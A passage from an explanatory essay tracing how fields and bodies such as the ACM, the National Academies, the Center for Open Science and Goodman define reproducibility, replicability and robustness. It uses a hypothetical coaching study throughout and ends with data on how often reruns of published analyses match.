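Here m is the general average, B is how far this particular laboratory tends to read high or low, and e is the error in this one measurement. If B and e are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. That gives the equation in the textbook that Plesser quotes:

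s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Suppose titrations in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 0.03 millilitres (the repeatability standard deviation, s_r), and the standard deviation between laboratories, s_L, is 0.04. The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, is then √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. A chemist who averages 100 titrations in one laboratory reduces the within-laboratory part from 0.03 to 0.003, but the average will still typically be off by about 0.04, because all 100 share that laboratory's bias.

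The same arithmetic applies to coaching. If every team in city A had identical tutors and materials, their estimates would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, only because of chance differences in the pupils they drew. If differences between the teams add a standard deviation of 2 points, the total rises to about 3.2 points. A metrologist could report both figures without deciding whether one team had "replicated" another.

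Even specialists mix up these definitions. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from a French institute, defines an intermediate condition in which the location stays the same but measurements are taken over a long time and other things may change. In an article about confused terminology, Plesser quotes this as the definition of reproducibility.

### A button under every figure

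Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford, led a group that wrote software to turn recordings of seismic waves into pictures of the rock underground. Readers of a published article could see the picture but not the program that made it. By 1990 he required his doctoral students to set up their theses so that colleagues could rebuild the figures with a single command. In a 1992 paper with Martin Karrenbach, he proposed attaching a button to each figure caption that would recalculate the figure from its data, parameters and programs. They offered this as a definition of reproducibility and added that judging it no longer took an expert, because "a clerk can do it". In this sense, reproducing a result means rerunning the original programs on the original data.

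The linguist Mark Liberman explains in Language Log's *Replicability vs. reproducibility* (2015) that Claerbout needed only one word because his group mostly analysed recordings the US Geological Survey had already published, so the question of collecting new data seldom came up. Scientists had called results "reproducible" long before this, and Liberman cites an example from 1883. But the difference between redoing an experiment and rerunning its analysis didn't matter much until researchers began analysing digital data by computer.

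The Stanford statistician David Donoho adopted and spread Claerbout's methods. In 2009 he and his colleagues rejected the idea that a checker should rewrite the software from scratch. They argued that if the new program gave a different answer, the two teams could find out why only by comparing their code and data in detail.

In 2006 Roger Peng and colleagues used "replication" for work by independent investigators with their own data, methods and laboratories. This was often impossible in epidemiology, because studies are expensive and some depend on events that can't be repeated, such as outbreaks. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed "reproducibility" as an attainable minimum, meaning that authors share their data and software so that others can check the results. Barba calls this pair of meanings the Claerbout/Donoho/Peng convention.

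### Drummond's reversal

Drummond (2009) worked on machine learning at Canada's National Research Council. His *Replicability is not Reproducibility* mainly criticized an article by sixteen authors in his field, who thought researchers could easily make their experiments reproducible by sharing all their code. Drummond objected both to this practice and to calling it reproducibility. He called it "replicability", the "poor cousin" of reproducibility, and summarized the difference as "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them."

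Drummond took his example from the history of physics. In the seventeenth century Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred other explanations, such as an irregularity in Jupiter's orbit. More than fifty years later, James Bradley found small shifts in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light could explain, and most scientists were convinced. Bradley had reproduced Rømer's result with a completely different experiment. Drummond argued that repeating Rømer's own observations would not have persuaded the doubters, and that the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more powerful it is.

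Drummond's argument is close to Wimsatt's for independent methods, and it faces Chambers's objection to conceptual replication that if the second experiment disagrees, it may have tested something else. Drummond was wrong that repeating an experiment exactly would do little more than catch fraud, because reruns also find honest coding errors.

Drummond's choice of words annoyed people even more than his argument. Barba thinks he swapped the terms arbitrarily, and Drummond did describe "replicability" as simply a label he had attached to a view. *Welcome to my Open Notebook* (2016), a researcher's online notes, contains the instruction "never cite Drummond 2009!" Liberman wants researchers to reject the new meanings because Claerbout's use of "reproducible" dates from about 1990 and Peng's distinction from 2006.

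But Drummond's usage has some support. Plesser agrees with it because experimental scientists already used "reproducibility" for results obtained by different people with different equipment, though he disagrees with Drummond about sharing code, which he thinks is essential for finding out why a rerun failed. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had proposed a similar distinction in 1991, with "replicability" for doing the same experiment again and "reproducibility" for doing a new one. One of Liberman's readers found Drummond's version more intuitive because a replica sounds more exact than a reproduction, and Liberman shared that intuition.

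The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang adopted Drummond's distinction in 2010, but Drummond did not keep to it for long. When he attacked the code-sharing movement again in *Reproducible Research* (2012), he used the movement's own name, "reproducible research."

### The ACM changes its mind

The reversal became official in 2016, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, approved badges for papers whose results someone else had checked. Its magazine, Communications of the ACM, announced that a paper would earn "Results Replicated" if the checkers used the authors' *artifacts*, such as software and datasets, and "Results Reproduced" if they worked completely independently.

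The ACM arrived at its usage through metrology. It treated the result of a computing experiment as a measurement of a virtual object, which makes the original team's software part of the measuring equipment. A second team that writes its own software is then like a chemist in another laboratory with different glassware, and chemists call that reproducibility. But software is easier to copy than glassware, so a second team can also use exactly the same equipment. The ACM added "replicability" to cover this case, as it explained in the policy now online as *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020).

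Barba was not persuaded. Metrologists have no definition of "replicability", and their definition of reproducibility could also describe a rerun, in which the operator, computer, place and time can all change while the object of study, the data, stays the same. The two readings differ over what counts as the instrument. If the code is part of the instrument, a rerun keeps the instrument fixed, but if the computer is the instrument, a rerun on a different computer changes it. *Toward a Compatible Reproducibility Taxonomy* (2018) pointed out that *computational* scientists, who use computers to study other things, and *computing* researchers, who study computers, had opposite definitions.

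Barba thought the ACM was very unlikely to back down, but it did so two years later. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) reports that its publications board voted to swap the two definitions after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, a US standards body. The ACM wanted its terms to be consistent with those of research communities outside computing. Badges awarded up to 14 May 2020 count as version 1.0, while later badges use the new definitions and count as version 1.1.

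The ACM's changeover was inconsistent. The archived page for version 1.0 still labels "Reproducibility" as work by a different team with a different setup, but the definition that follows has the team using the authors' own artifacts. The ACM announced that it would leave old badges on documents unchanged, but according to a note on the archived page, it was updating all earlier badges. Anyone who finds "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2018 therefore has to work out which definition applies.

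### Barba's three groups

Barba sorted the literature by asking whether authors distinguish the two words and, if so, which one they use for a rerun.

Group A, where Barba puts political science and economics, makes no distinction between "reproduce" and "replicate". In a well-known 1995 paper on standards in political science, Gary King used "replication" 96 times and the verb "reproduce" only twice. Group B1 follows Claerbout and Peng, using "reproduce" for a rerun and "replicate" for a new study. It is the largest group, with ten fields, including signal processing, epidemiology, clinical studies and statistics. Group B2 uses the words the other way round. In 2018 it contained computer science, because of the ACM, and microbiology and immunology, because of definitions from the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology.

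Barba's sorting is rough. She included works she happened to have read and others from what she calls a random walk through Google Scholar, so the size of each group doesn't measure how common its usage is. Some assignments are also debatable. A commenter on Language Log's *Replicate vs. reproduce (or vice versa?)* (2018) objected that biomedical research belongs in group A, since Barba herself says that the US National Institutes of Health draws no particular distinction between the words. One person can also move between groups. The Open Science Collaboration, which repeated about 100 psychology studies, announced in 2012 that it would ignore the distinction, but its lead author, Brian Nosek, later gave the B1 definitions of the two words in an interview.

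### One word with many adjectives

Social scientists mostly had only the word "replication" and added adjectives to distinguish one kind of check from another. Clemens collected dozens of these terms and sorted them by his own distinction between replication and robustness. The table gives one example from each of five fields.

| Field | Proposed by | Replication, by Clemens's rule | Robustness, by Clemens's rule |
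|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Pesaran, 2003 | "Narrow sense" replication | "Wide sense" replication |
| Political science | Herrnson, 1995 | "Verification" reanalysis | "Replication" reanalysis |
| Psychology | Lykken, 1968 | Literal or operational replication | Constructive replication |
| Sociology | Finifter, 1972 | Identical replication | Virtual or systematic replication |
| Business | Madden and colleagues, 1995 | Duplication | Operational replication |

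"Replication" has been used both for copying a study closely and for changing it. So has "operational replication", which means a close copy in Lykken's work in psychology and a changed study in Madden's business research. In political science, King and Paul Herrnson contradicted each other in the same year. King called it replication when the same data and code produced the published numbers, while Herrnson insisted that replication required different data, collected independently.

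The columns in Clemens's table don't quite follow his rule, though. He lists Peng's "replication" on the robustness side, but Peng meant a new study with new data, which Clemens would count as a replication if the sample came from the same population. The same is true of Daniel Hamermesh's "statistical replication", which applies the same model to different but comparable data. The table is better evidence that researchers kept needing to separate reruns from everything else than that they kept drawing the line where Clemens does.

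Journals also disagreed. The *American Economic Review* asks authors for data and programs that permit "replication", meaning getting the published results from the original files. The *Journal of Applied Econometrics* also counts tests on data from other countries and periods as replication. One journal could therefore accept that the coaching study replicates, while another reported that it failed to replicate because a team found no effect in city B.

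### Attempts at a standard

The National Academies' committee reviewed these conflicts in 2019 and chose the B1 meanings. Its report defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results from separate studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data. The committee calls a result "generalizable" if it is consistent across studies of different contexts or populations.

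The National Academies committee has no name for an analysis that applies a different method to the same data, such as adding earlier test scores to the coaching regression. This isn't a reproduction because the method has changed, and replication requires new data. The distinction between replication and generalization is also vague. The committee allows replications in a "new lab or context" with different methods, so a study in city B could be either.

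The Center for Open Science, the organisation that Nosek leads, settled on its own definitions in December 2025. It had reason to, since its "Reproducibility Projects" had collected new data, and its mission statement used "reproducibility" to mean credibility in general. Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) sets out three checks:

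- *Reproducibility* investigates the same question with the same data and the same analysis.
- *Robustness* uses the same data with "justifiable alternative analyses".
- *Replicability* uses independent data.

The next table applies five vocabularies to the coaching follow-ups.

| Follow-up | Peng | Drummond | National Academies | Center for Open Science | Clemens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Reproduction | Replication | Reproduction | Reproduction | Replication |
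| Repeat study in city A | Replication | Reproduction | Replication | Replication | Replication |
| Reanalysis | No separate word | Reproduction | No separate word | Robustness | Robustness |
| Extension to city B | Replication | Reproduction | Generalizability | Replication | Robustness |
| New test in city A | Replication | Reproduction | Replication | Replication | Robustness |

The Center and Clemens agree about the repeat study and the reanalysis. They disagree about city B because the Center looks at whether the data are independent, while Clemens looks at whether the answer should be the same. The Center's test is much easier to apply, since anyone can see whether a team collected new data. But under that test, a null result in city B counts as a failed replication, which Clemens wanted to prevent.

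The Center also chose "repeatability" as an umbrella term for all three checks, and describes the term as new. Chemists and metrologists were already using it for the narrowest check of all, the spread of one team's measurements over a short time. The ACM uses it when researchers can reliably repeat their own computations. The same month the Center published its definitions, ISO issued a new edition of its standard on measuring "repeatability and reproducibility", with the old meanings. A chemist who reports good repeatability is claiming only that one laboratory gets consistent readings, but a reader who knows the Center's vocabulary could think the finding had survived new data and a reanalysis.

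The Center's paper *A Brief Glossary of Terms about Repeatability* calls its definitions of the other three words "emerging standard definitions". That is fair for "reproducibility" and "replicability", especially since the ACM's change, but people keep proposing new schemes. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) has five categories: repeatability, dependent and independent reproducibility, and direct and conceptual replicability. Goodman instead kept one noun and put an adjective in front of it.

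### What counts as the same

Nearly all of these definitions depend on the word "same", and researchers in different fields worry about different things changing. Psychologists and epidemiologists repeat a study by following the same procedure with new people, so the sample varies. Chemists can send portions of one solution to every laboratory, so the instrument and the person using it vary. In Claerbout's kind of work, the recordings never change, so only the code and the computer can vary.

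Suppose a second team re-marks the original 400 pupils' answer papers. To a metrologist this looks like a test of reproducibility, because different operators are measuring the same objects. Clemens would call it verification, a kind of replication, because the team is remeasuring the same sample. Under the Center's definitions, the answer depends on what "the data" are, since the team has the same papers but has produced new scores, though hardly independent ones.

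People also disagree about what to call a test that uses new code, even when they follow Claerbout. If a team writes a new program from the description in the coaching paper and runs it on the original scores, the Center would call this a reproduction, because the data and the analysis are the same. But the founders of *ReScience*, a journal for computational work, use "replicating" for writing and running new software from a published description. Under the ACM's current definitions, in *Artifact Review and Badging*, it is also a replication if the team develops everything independently.

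Simulations make the distinction harder still to draw, because the program produces its own data. A team that reruns another team's simulation with different random numbers gets new data from the same code. Even identical code can give different results on different computers. One of Liberman's readers quotes an article in *Nature Geoscience* on weather models, in which tiny rounding differences between computers grow as the simulation runs. Modellers therefore run the simulation many times, much as a chemist repeats a titration, and report probabilities.

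In laboratory biology, almost everything can vary at once. In *Build Confidence in Science by Embracing Uncertainty Rather Than Chasing Reproducibility* (2025), Anne Plant of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes five government laboratories that measured how toxic the same nanoparticles were to cells. Their first results were very different, and they got similar ones only after years of control experiments to find out which differences between the laboratories mattered, such as the number of cells. Plant thinks this work is worth doing for regulation but not for most basic research. She points out that with enough uncontrolled variables, two laboratories may be performing different experiments.

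In *Better Ways to Evaluate Research Results*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the biologist Keith Yamamoto replies to Plant by dividing "reproducibility" into two classes. *Replicability* is whether one laboratory can reproduce another's results, which Plant thinks requires exactly matched conditions. *Robustness* is whether a finding persists under different experimental conditions. Yamamoto's sense of robustness requires a new experiment, while the Center's requires the original data, so "robustness" now has incompatible meanings too. Yamamoto's usage suits biologists, who routinely check whether someone else's finding holds in their own cells or animals before building on it. Economists usually can't do that, but they can easily change a regression.

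Yamamoto concludes that programmes to reproduce published work are a waste of money, because neither kind of check can confirm or refute a claim. Olavo Amaral, who helped to run a Brazilian project that made 143 attempts to replicate 56 laboratory experiments, disagrees. Researchers asked to explain the failed attempts almost always blamed differences between the protocols, even when several attempts with different protocols had all found an effect in the opposite direction from the original. If the protocols were the problem, those attempts should also have disagreed with one another, so the original result was more likely a fluke.

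## Goodman's three kinds of reproducibility

Each field had its reasons for using "replication" and "reproduction" as it did, so any ruling on which word belonged to which check was bound to meet objections. Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, suggested keeping the single word "reproducibility" and adding an adjective to show whether the writer means a study's methods, its results or the inferences people draw from it.

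Steven Goodman, of Stanford's medical school, had tried out the idea at a 2015 workshop, which the organisers wrote up in the National Academies' *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Studying Reproducibility* (2016). He pointed out that even specialists switched between terms, quoting a paper on preclinical research that used "inability to replicate" and "irreproducibility" as synonyms. When an audience member complained that the field had no clear conceptual framework, Goodman answered that people might agree on the underlying ideas more easily than on the language. The published proposal also drew on a survey of the literature. According to *Quantitative reproducibility analysis for identifying reproducible targets from high-throughput experiments* (2017), Goodman and his co-authors looked at papers with "reproducibility" in the title, abstract or keywords and found that the word's meaning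 varied between papers.

### Methods, results and inferences

**Methods reproducibility** means that researchers have given enough detail about their procedures and data for someone else to repeat the procedures exactly. If the coaching team publishes its lesson plans, the pupils' scores and its code, the study has methods reproducibility, even if no one uses the files. Sense About Science USA's *What do we mean by “reproducibility”?* (2016), by Stephanie Wykstra, compares this to having the recipe for a cake.

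It is hard to say how detailed the recipe should be. Wykstra asks whether a cookbook should give the temperature of the eggs and butter, or the speed of mixing. Scientifically Sound's blog post *What does research reproducibility mean?*, which has the same title as the 2016 paper, gives the example of a test on cells, whose result can depend on the machine, the day and how the equipment was calibrated. Published papers seldom include all these details.

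A study can have methods reproducibility and still be wrong. The coaching team's files contained the faulty line of code that gave 20 pupils extra marks, and another researcher was able to find it because the team shared those files. At the workshop, Goodman quoted Roger Peng's warning that being able to reproduce an analysis doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

**Results reproducibility** means getting the same results from an independent study whose procedures match the original as closely as possible. Wykstra compares this to using the recipe and baking the same cake. The second coaching study in city A was an attempt at this, with 400 new pupils and the same lessons and test.

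**Inferential reproducibility** means drawing the same conclusions from an independent replication or from a reanalysis of the original study. The reanalyst who added earlier test scores got a gap of 3 points instead of 5, but if she still concludes that coaching helps, she has reproduced the inference.

People can also agree on the numbers and disagree about the conclusion. Wykstra explains that Goodman and his co-authors attribute some of this disagreement to different prior beliefs. Suppose two ministry officials read both coaching studies and accept the pooled gap of 3.5 points. One has watched many such programmes fail, and gives this one a 10% chance of adding 5 points and a 90% chance of adding nothing. The other gives it a 60% chance of adding 5 points. The pooled result is about five times as likely if coaching adds 5 points as if it adds nothing, so the first official ends up at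 about 35% and the second at about 88%. They would probably give the minister opposite advice. Goodman and his co-authors thought this might be the most important of their three concepts, because the point of checking is to reach a view about the question.

### What "results reproducibility" was meant to settle

The most immediate benefit of the term "results reproducibility" is that readers can tell it refers to a repeat study without working out whether the writer follows Claerbout's terminology or Drummond's. Plesser welcomed the proposal for this reason. "Reproducible", "replicable" and "repeatable" mean nearly the same thing in everyday English, so he thought an explicit label would work better than another attempt to distinguish them. In his comparison, methods and results reproducibility each had a counterpart in both Claerbout's terminology and the ACM's original terminology, under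 opposite names, but inferential reproducibility had no counterpart in either.

The term also separates agreement between results from agreement between conclusions. Some researchers already make this distinction. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by Florian Naudet and colleagues that sorted papers into four groups, including "not fully reproduced but same conclusion". Other researchers seem to make little use of it. In the SCORE project, described in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the teams could weigh the evidence in many ways when judging whether each claim had replicated, but their judgements had a correlation of 0.98 with whether the new result was statistically significant in the original direction.

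Goodman's other aim was to stop people treating reproducibility as a synonym for truth. He and his co-authors called it an "imperfect surrogate for scientific truth". Wykstra agreed but asked who was making this mistake, since they hadn't said. *Transparent, Open, and Reproducible Prevention Science* (2022) gives a fair answer, reporting that people commonly take low reproducibility rates as evidence that more published findings are false than anyone had believed.

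A result can be reproducible and still false if the study has a built-in bias, such as the one from keen parents, that every close repeat copies. Tyner and colleagues give the same warning about SCORE, where an original study and its replication may share a confound or a faulty measure. Goodman told the workshop that scientists are right to trust a clinical trial more than an observational study with the same standard error, and that no formula captures all the reasons why.

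He also described a case in which investigators used the language of reproducibility when they were trying to find out whether findings were true. C. Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis could reproduce only 6 of 53 landmark experiments in preclinical cancer research. Begley told the lead scientist on one experiment that his team had redone it 50 times without getting the published result. The scientist replied that the original laboratory had done it six times, got the result once, and published that one because it made the best story. Goodman admired Begley and Ellis's persistence but thought they had gone beyond replication, because they were trying to find out whether the phenomenon existed at all, which a single matched repeat can't establish.

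### What the term leaves open

The definition requires procedures matched "as closely as possible", and how close that is depends on the subject. At the workshop, Goodman said that many different experiments could test whether patriotic symbols influence how people vote, but far fewer could find the right dose of aspirin to prevent heart attacks. A matched repeat of the aspirin study is easy to recognise, while psychologists could disagree about what counts as one for the patriotic symbols study. Psychologists have terms for direct, close and conceptual replication, and Goodman noted that biomedicine has no such language. That may be why a definition from a medical school doesn't include degrees of closeness.

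The phrase "as possible" causes a further problem because it makes the label depend on what the second team was able to do. Suppose a team in city B cannot recruit pupils in city A, so it copies the lessons and the test and matches the original as closely as it can. Another team runs an identical study in city B, although it could easily have gone back to city A. Read literally, the definition would cover only the first team's study.

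It is also unclear what counts as the same result. In his talk Goodman described reproducing results as finding the same evidence "with the same strength". The two coaching studies in city A have P values of 0.046 and 0.42, so the second is much weaker evidence, although the two estimates are statistically compatible. Goodman doubted definitions that rely on significance alone, such as one from a US National Science Foundation subcommittee that described a failure to replicate as one study finding a significant relationship and the next not finding it. In clinical research, he said, nobody would think either study had refuted the other. Clinical researchers would analyse the two together, whereas researchers in some other fields would see a crisis.

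Pooling doesn't answer the question either, as the statistician Yoav Benjamini explained at the same workshop. A meta-analysis tests whether there is evidence of an effect in *at least one* study, but Benjamini requires evidence in *at least two* to call a result replicable. With only two studies, both have to be convincing, so he uses the larger P value. The pooled coaching result is just significant, with a P value of about 0.048, but by Benjamini's standard the P value is 0.42. He also pointed out that whether an analysis can be rerun is a property of the study, while replicability is a property of the result and can be shown only by looking at other studies. Goodman's terms differ in the same way, since a journal editor can check methods reproducibility before publishing a paper, but nobody can check results reproducibility until another team has repeated the study.

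Heyard and colleagues found 50 metrics that researchers had used or proposed for measuring reproducibility. They define reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of its replications, and they say this is equivalent to Goodman's results reproducibility. But they allow "agreement" to mean anything from identical numbers to matching conclusions, and Goodman had put matching conclusions in a separate category, inferential reproducibility.

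### Where robustness belongs

None of the three terms refers to robustness, although Goodman had discussed it in his talk, where he listed six goals of replication. Four came from a 2002 paper by Bayarri and Mayoral: reducing random error by analysing the original and new experiments together, confirming the original conclusions, seeing whether they still hold when conditions change slightly or moderately, and detecting bias in the original experiment. Goodman added the other two, which were learning how robust a result is, meaning how well it resists minor or moderate changes in the experiment or the analysis, and learning how far it generalises to untested situations.

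These goals overlap. Changing the conditions slightly to see whether a conclusion holds is hard to distinguish from testing its robustness. Goodman called the border between robustness and generalizability "indistinct", arguing that a finding with no generality wouldn't be science. Even the coaching result was meant to apply to pupils in city A whom the first team never met. Next year's pupils are a little further from the pupils first studied, and pupils in city B are further still, but there is no obvious point where a test of robustness becomes a test of generalizability.

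Goodman's robustness is therefore broader than the Center for Open Science's, which covers only new analyses of the same data. Under Goodman's definition, a replication is also one way to learn about robustness, whereas Clemens insists on keeping the two apart. A reanalysis that changes the number but not the conclusion can be described as having inferential reproducibility. Goodman's scheme has no term for how much the number changed, which a multiverse analysis measures.

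### New code on old data

Plesser, a computational neuroscientist, stretched the terms when he applied them to his own field. He considered researchers who analyse existing recordings and assumed that the data stay fixed. In that case, he wrote, methods reproducibility means running the same code again and getting the same results. Results reproducibility still requires the original data but allows different code, such as another analysis package.

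But the definition that Plesser had just reported requires an *independent study*. His reading follows from his table, where he lists results reproducibility beside Claerbout's "replicability", which he defines as writing new software from a published description. The reading also makes sense for people who can't easily collect new data. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2024) likewise applies the term to a follow-up study that reimplements the original algorithm. But Daniele Fanelli, one of the three people who proposed the term, describes the reproducibility of results in *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* (2019) as applying the same methods to new data.

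The difference matters when a check fails. Suppose a third team writes its own program from the description in the coaching paper and runs it on the original 400 scores. The new program wouldn't contain the bug, so the team would get a gap of 4 points instead of 5. On Plesser's reading, the finding has failed a test of results reproducibility. A reader using Fanelli's meaning would assume that a new sample had given a different answer, and might blame chance for a programming mistake. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) avoid this confusion in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*. When they had a paper's data but not its program, they wrote new code and counted this as a reproduction, along with reruns of the original code.

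### Five follow-ups in four vocabularies

The table sorts the five coaching follow-ups under Goodman's terms and three of the vocabularies already described.

| Follow-up | Clemens | National Academies | Center for Open Science | Goodman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with corrected code | Replication | Reproduction | Reproduction | Methods reproducibility |
| Repeat study in city A | Replication | Replication | Replication | Results reproducibility |
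| Reanalysis with earlier scores | Robustness | No term | Robustness | Inferential reproducibility |
| Extension to city B | Robustness | *Undecided:* replication or generalizability | Replication | *Undecided:* results reproducibility if city B is a close enough match |
| New test in city A | Robustness | Replication | Replication | *Undecided:* inferential reproducibility if the study counts as a replication |

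Goodman's column is a slightly awkward fit because his terms name what a check shows to be repeatable, while the other three columns name the kind of check. For example, the second coaching study bears on both results and inferential reproducibility, since the second team has to reach a conclusion as well as a number.

The definitions from Clemens and the Center for Open Science leave no cells undecided, because the Center looks only at whether the data are independent and Clemens counts every doubtful case as a robustness test. The National Academies' and Goodman's definitions both depend on how similar the studies are. The National Academies' 2019 committee allows a replication under "sufficiently similar conditions", so somebody has to decide whether cities A and B are similar enough.

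The vocabularies clash most sharply over City B, where the Center would call the absence of the gap a failed replication and Clemens would call it only a lack of robustness. Goodman's terms don't settle which label is right. Fanelli later leans towards the Center's classification, but also towards Clemens's conclusion that a second team sampling from a similar but perhaps not identical population can get a different answer even if the first team's methods were sound.

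### Asking what a study generalises to

In a letter to *Nature Methods*, the statisticians Ron Kenett and Galit Shmueli argued that the usual definitions amount to a "laundry list" of conditions that stay constant and conditions that change. They proposed starting instead from the original claim, with researchers saying what they are trying to generalise to. This would make clear why the researchers held some conditions constant and changed others.

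This question works better for city B than any of the four vocabularies. If the coaching team says its result applies to this year's pupils in city A, a fair test needs new pupils from city A. If the team says the result applies to any large city, city B is a fair test and the zero counts against its claim. The same question helps with the new test. Spoken problems are a fair check if the team cares about the skill, but not if it cares only about this particular exam.

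A separate word for a rerun is still useful under this proposal, because a rerun checks whether 5 was the right number for the original 400 pupils and doesn't generalise to anything. Naming the target also doesn't settle how different two estimates must be before they conflict. Like Nosek and Errington's definition of replication, the proposal works best if authors commit themselves before the new results are in.

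Labels also have uses that a sentence about generalisation can't serve. Journals need names for the checks they require, and people need search terms to find earlier attempts at a study. The two proposals work best together. "As closely matched as possible" is vague because it doesn't specify which features have to match, and stating the intended generalisation would identify them. The second team should keep the features that are fixed in the claim, and can change those the claim is supposed to generalise across.

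### Who uses the terms

Heriot-Watt University's record of the 2016 paper showed 726 Scopus citations by March 2026. That is a lot for a short article about terminology, but some authors cite it without using its terms, only to support the statement that the terminology is a mess.

Goodman's terms have caught on most clearly in medicine and laboratory biology, though their definitions have shifted. *Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care* (2018) distinguishes results reproducibility from inferential reproducibility in clinical studies. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* (2020), on research with laboratory mice, uses all three terms, as does *Reproducible image handling and analysis* (2021), on microscope and similar images. In the critical care review, inferential reproducibility means that independent analyses of one dataset lead to the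 same conclusions. In the mouse review, it means reaching similar conclusions from the same analysis. Neither definition includes conclusions drawn from a new study, which Goodman's does.

"Results reproducibility" has held up better. All three of these papers use it for a new, independent study, so outside computational work the term mostly has the meaning Goodman intended. But the mouse review and the imaging paper both explain that it is also known as replication, which is the word the new term was supposed to replace and the one people still understand. The mouse review also divides replication studies into direct and conceptual ones, so it isn't clear that its use of the term would exclude the new coaching test.

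The National Academies' 2019 committee and the Center for Open Science both kept two terms instead of adopting Goodman's three, as did the ACM when it swapped its definitions. In AI research, Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, considered the National Academies' definition too strict because it allows no change in the data or code. They preferred one of Gundersen's, in which independent investigators reach the same conclusions by following the documentation that the original investigators shared. This definition combines Goodman's methods and inferential reproducibility, and they discuss his paper only in the supplementary material. Simkus, Coolen-Maturi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reproducibility*, still complain of a lack of standard definitions and propose five types of reproducibility.

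Many researchers don't define "reproducibility" at all. Heyard and colleagues looked at 49 papers from large projects that tried to measure reproducibility and found a clear definition in only 23. Their own review uses terms from a 2024 glossary by iRISE, a consortium that works on improving reproducibility. In that glossary, "reproducibility" means agreement between a study and its replications, and "replicability" means that others could repeat the study from what its authors reported. This definition of replicability is close to what Goodman calls methods reproducibility. Fanelli is one of the glossary's nine authors, according to the reference list in FORRT's *Quantifying reproducibility*.

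## Whether the checks give different verdicts

A finding can pass any two of these checks and fail the third, which is the main reason the argument over names matters. If a finding that passed one check always passed the others, a journal could rerun the authors' code, which takes little effort, and skip the reanalysis and the repeat study.

### Four versions of the coaching study

Suppose first that coaching does nothing. The researchers try ten rules for leaving out pupils with patchy records, and publish the result from the only rule that gives a significant gap. Anyone who reruns their code will get exactly the published number, because the rule is in the code. Anyone who reanalyses the data with one of the other nine rules will find no significant effect.

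In the second version, coaching also does nothing and the researchers analyse their data sensibly, but the lottery happened to pick pupils who did well on the day of the test. Reanalysing the data often won't reveal this. If the estimates from two analyses have a correlation of 0.9, about 60% of the false gains in the first would also appear in the second, but only 2.5% would appear in a new sample.

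The third version has no lottery, and keen parents sign their children up. The coached pupils were already 10 points ahead the year before, and half of that head start carries over, which accounts for the whole 5-point gap. Each year a new team recruits pupils in the same way and again finds a gap of about 5 points. Adding the earlier scores to the regression removes the gap, but if nobody had kept those scores, the finding could pass all three checks and still be false. Similarly, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a defect in shared software can lead several laboratories to the same artefact.

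In the fourth version, coaching really adds 4.7 points, but someone swaps two digits and the paper reports 7.4, so a rerun doesn't match the paper. Every sensible specification still shows that coaching helps, and so does a large new study.

| Version | Rerun | Reanalysis | Repeat study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient exclusion rule | Pass | Fail | Probably fail |
| Lucky sample | Pass | Pass | Fail |
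| Keen parents | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Swapped digits | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The checks could still tend to agree. A careful team probably writes clean code and chooses sensible specifications, and a large true effect is easy to find again. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) found that stronger published results did better on two of the checks. It compared claims based on the same natural experiment (an event that happened to affect some firms or people and not others). When a claim's t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was about 2.7 times as large, the claim was 29 percentage points more likely to reproduce, and the share of analyses that supported it was 20 points higher. That makes sense, because a result far above the significance threshold can shrink more and still be significant.

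### How often a rerun matches

Miske and colleagues carried out the reruns for SCORE. They took 600 quantitative papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, according to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* They first checked whether the authors had shared their files. Only 24% of the papers came with data, and 20% with both data and code.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports tests of 143 papers. The new results matched the published ones at least approximately for 74% of the papers and precisely for 54%. When the authors had shared both data and code, the figures were 91% and 77%. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset from a public source, such as census records, the figures were 38% and 11%.

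The 11% mostly measures how hard it is to follow somebody else's description of data cleaning. WesternU's summary lists several reasons a rerun can fail even when the finding is correct, including errors by the person checking, differences between computers and ambiguous descriptions. Clemens would want a failed rerun to be somebody's fault. An ambiguous description of data cleaning is a fault, but a much milder one than he had in mind.

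The 74% also may not hold for the papers nobody could test. Authors who share their files may be more careful than those who don't, or they may just publish in journals that require it. The proportion of sampled journals that required data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025, so newer papers might do better.

*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project by the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research. Sixty-seven teams checked 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025, about 44% of those eligible. The results depended heavily on which file the teams started from.

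| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partially | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

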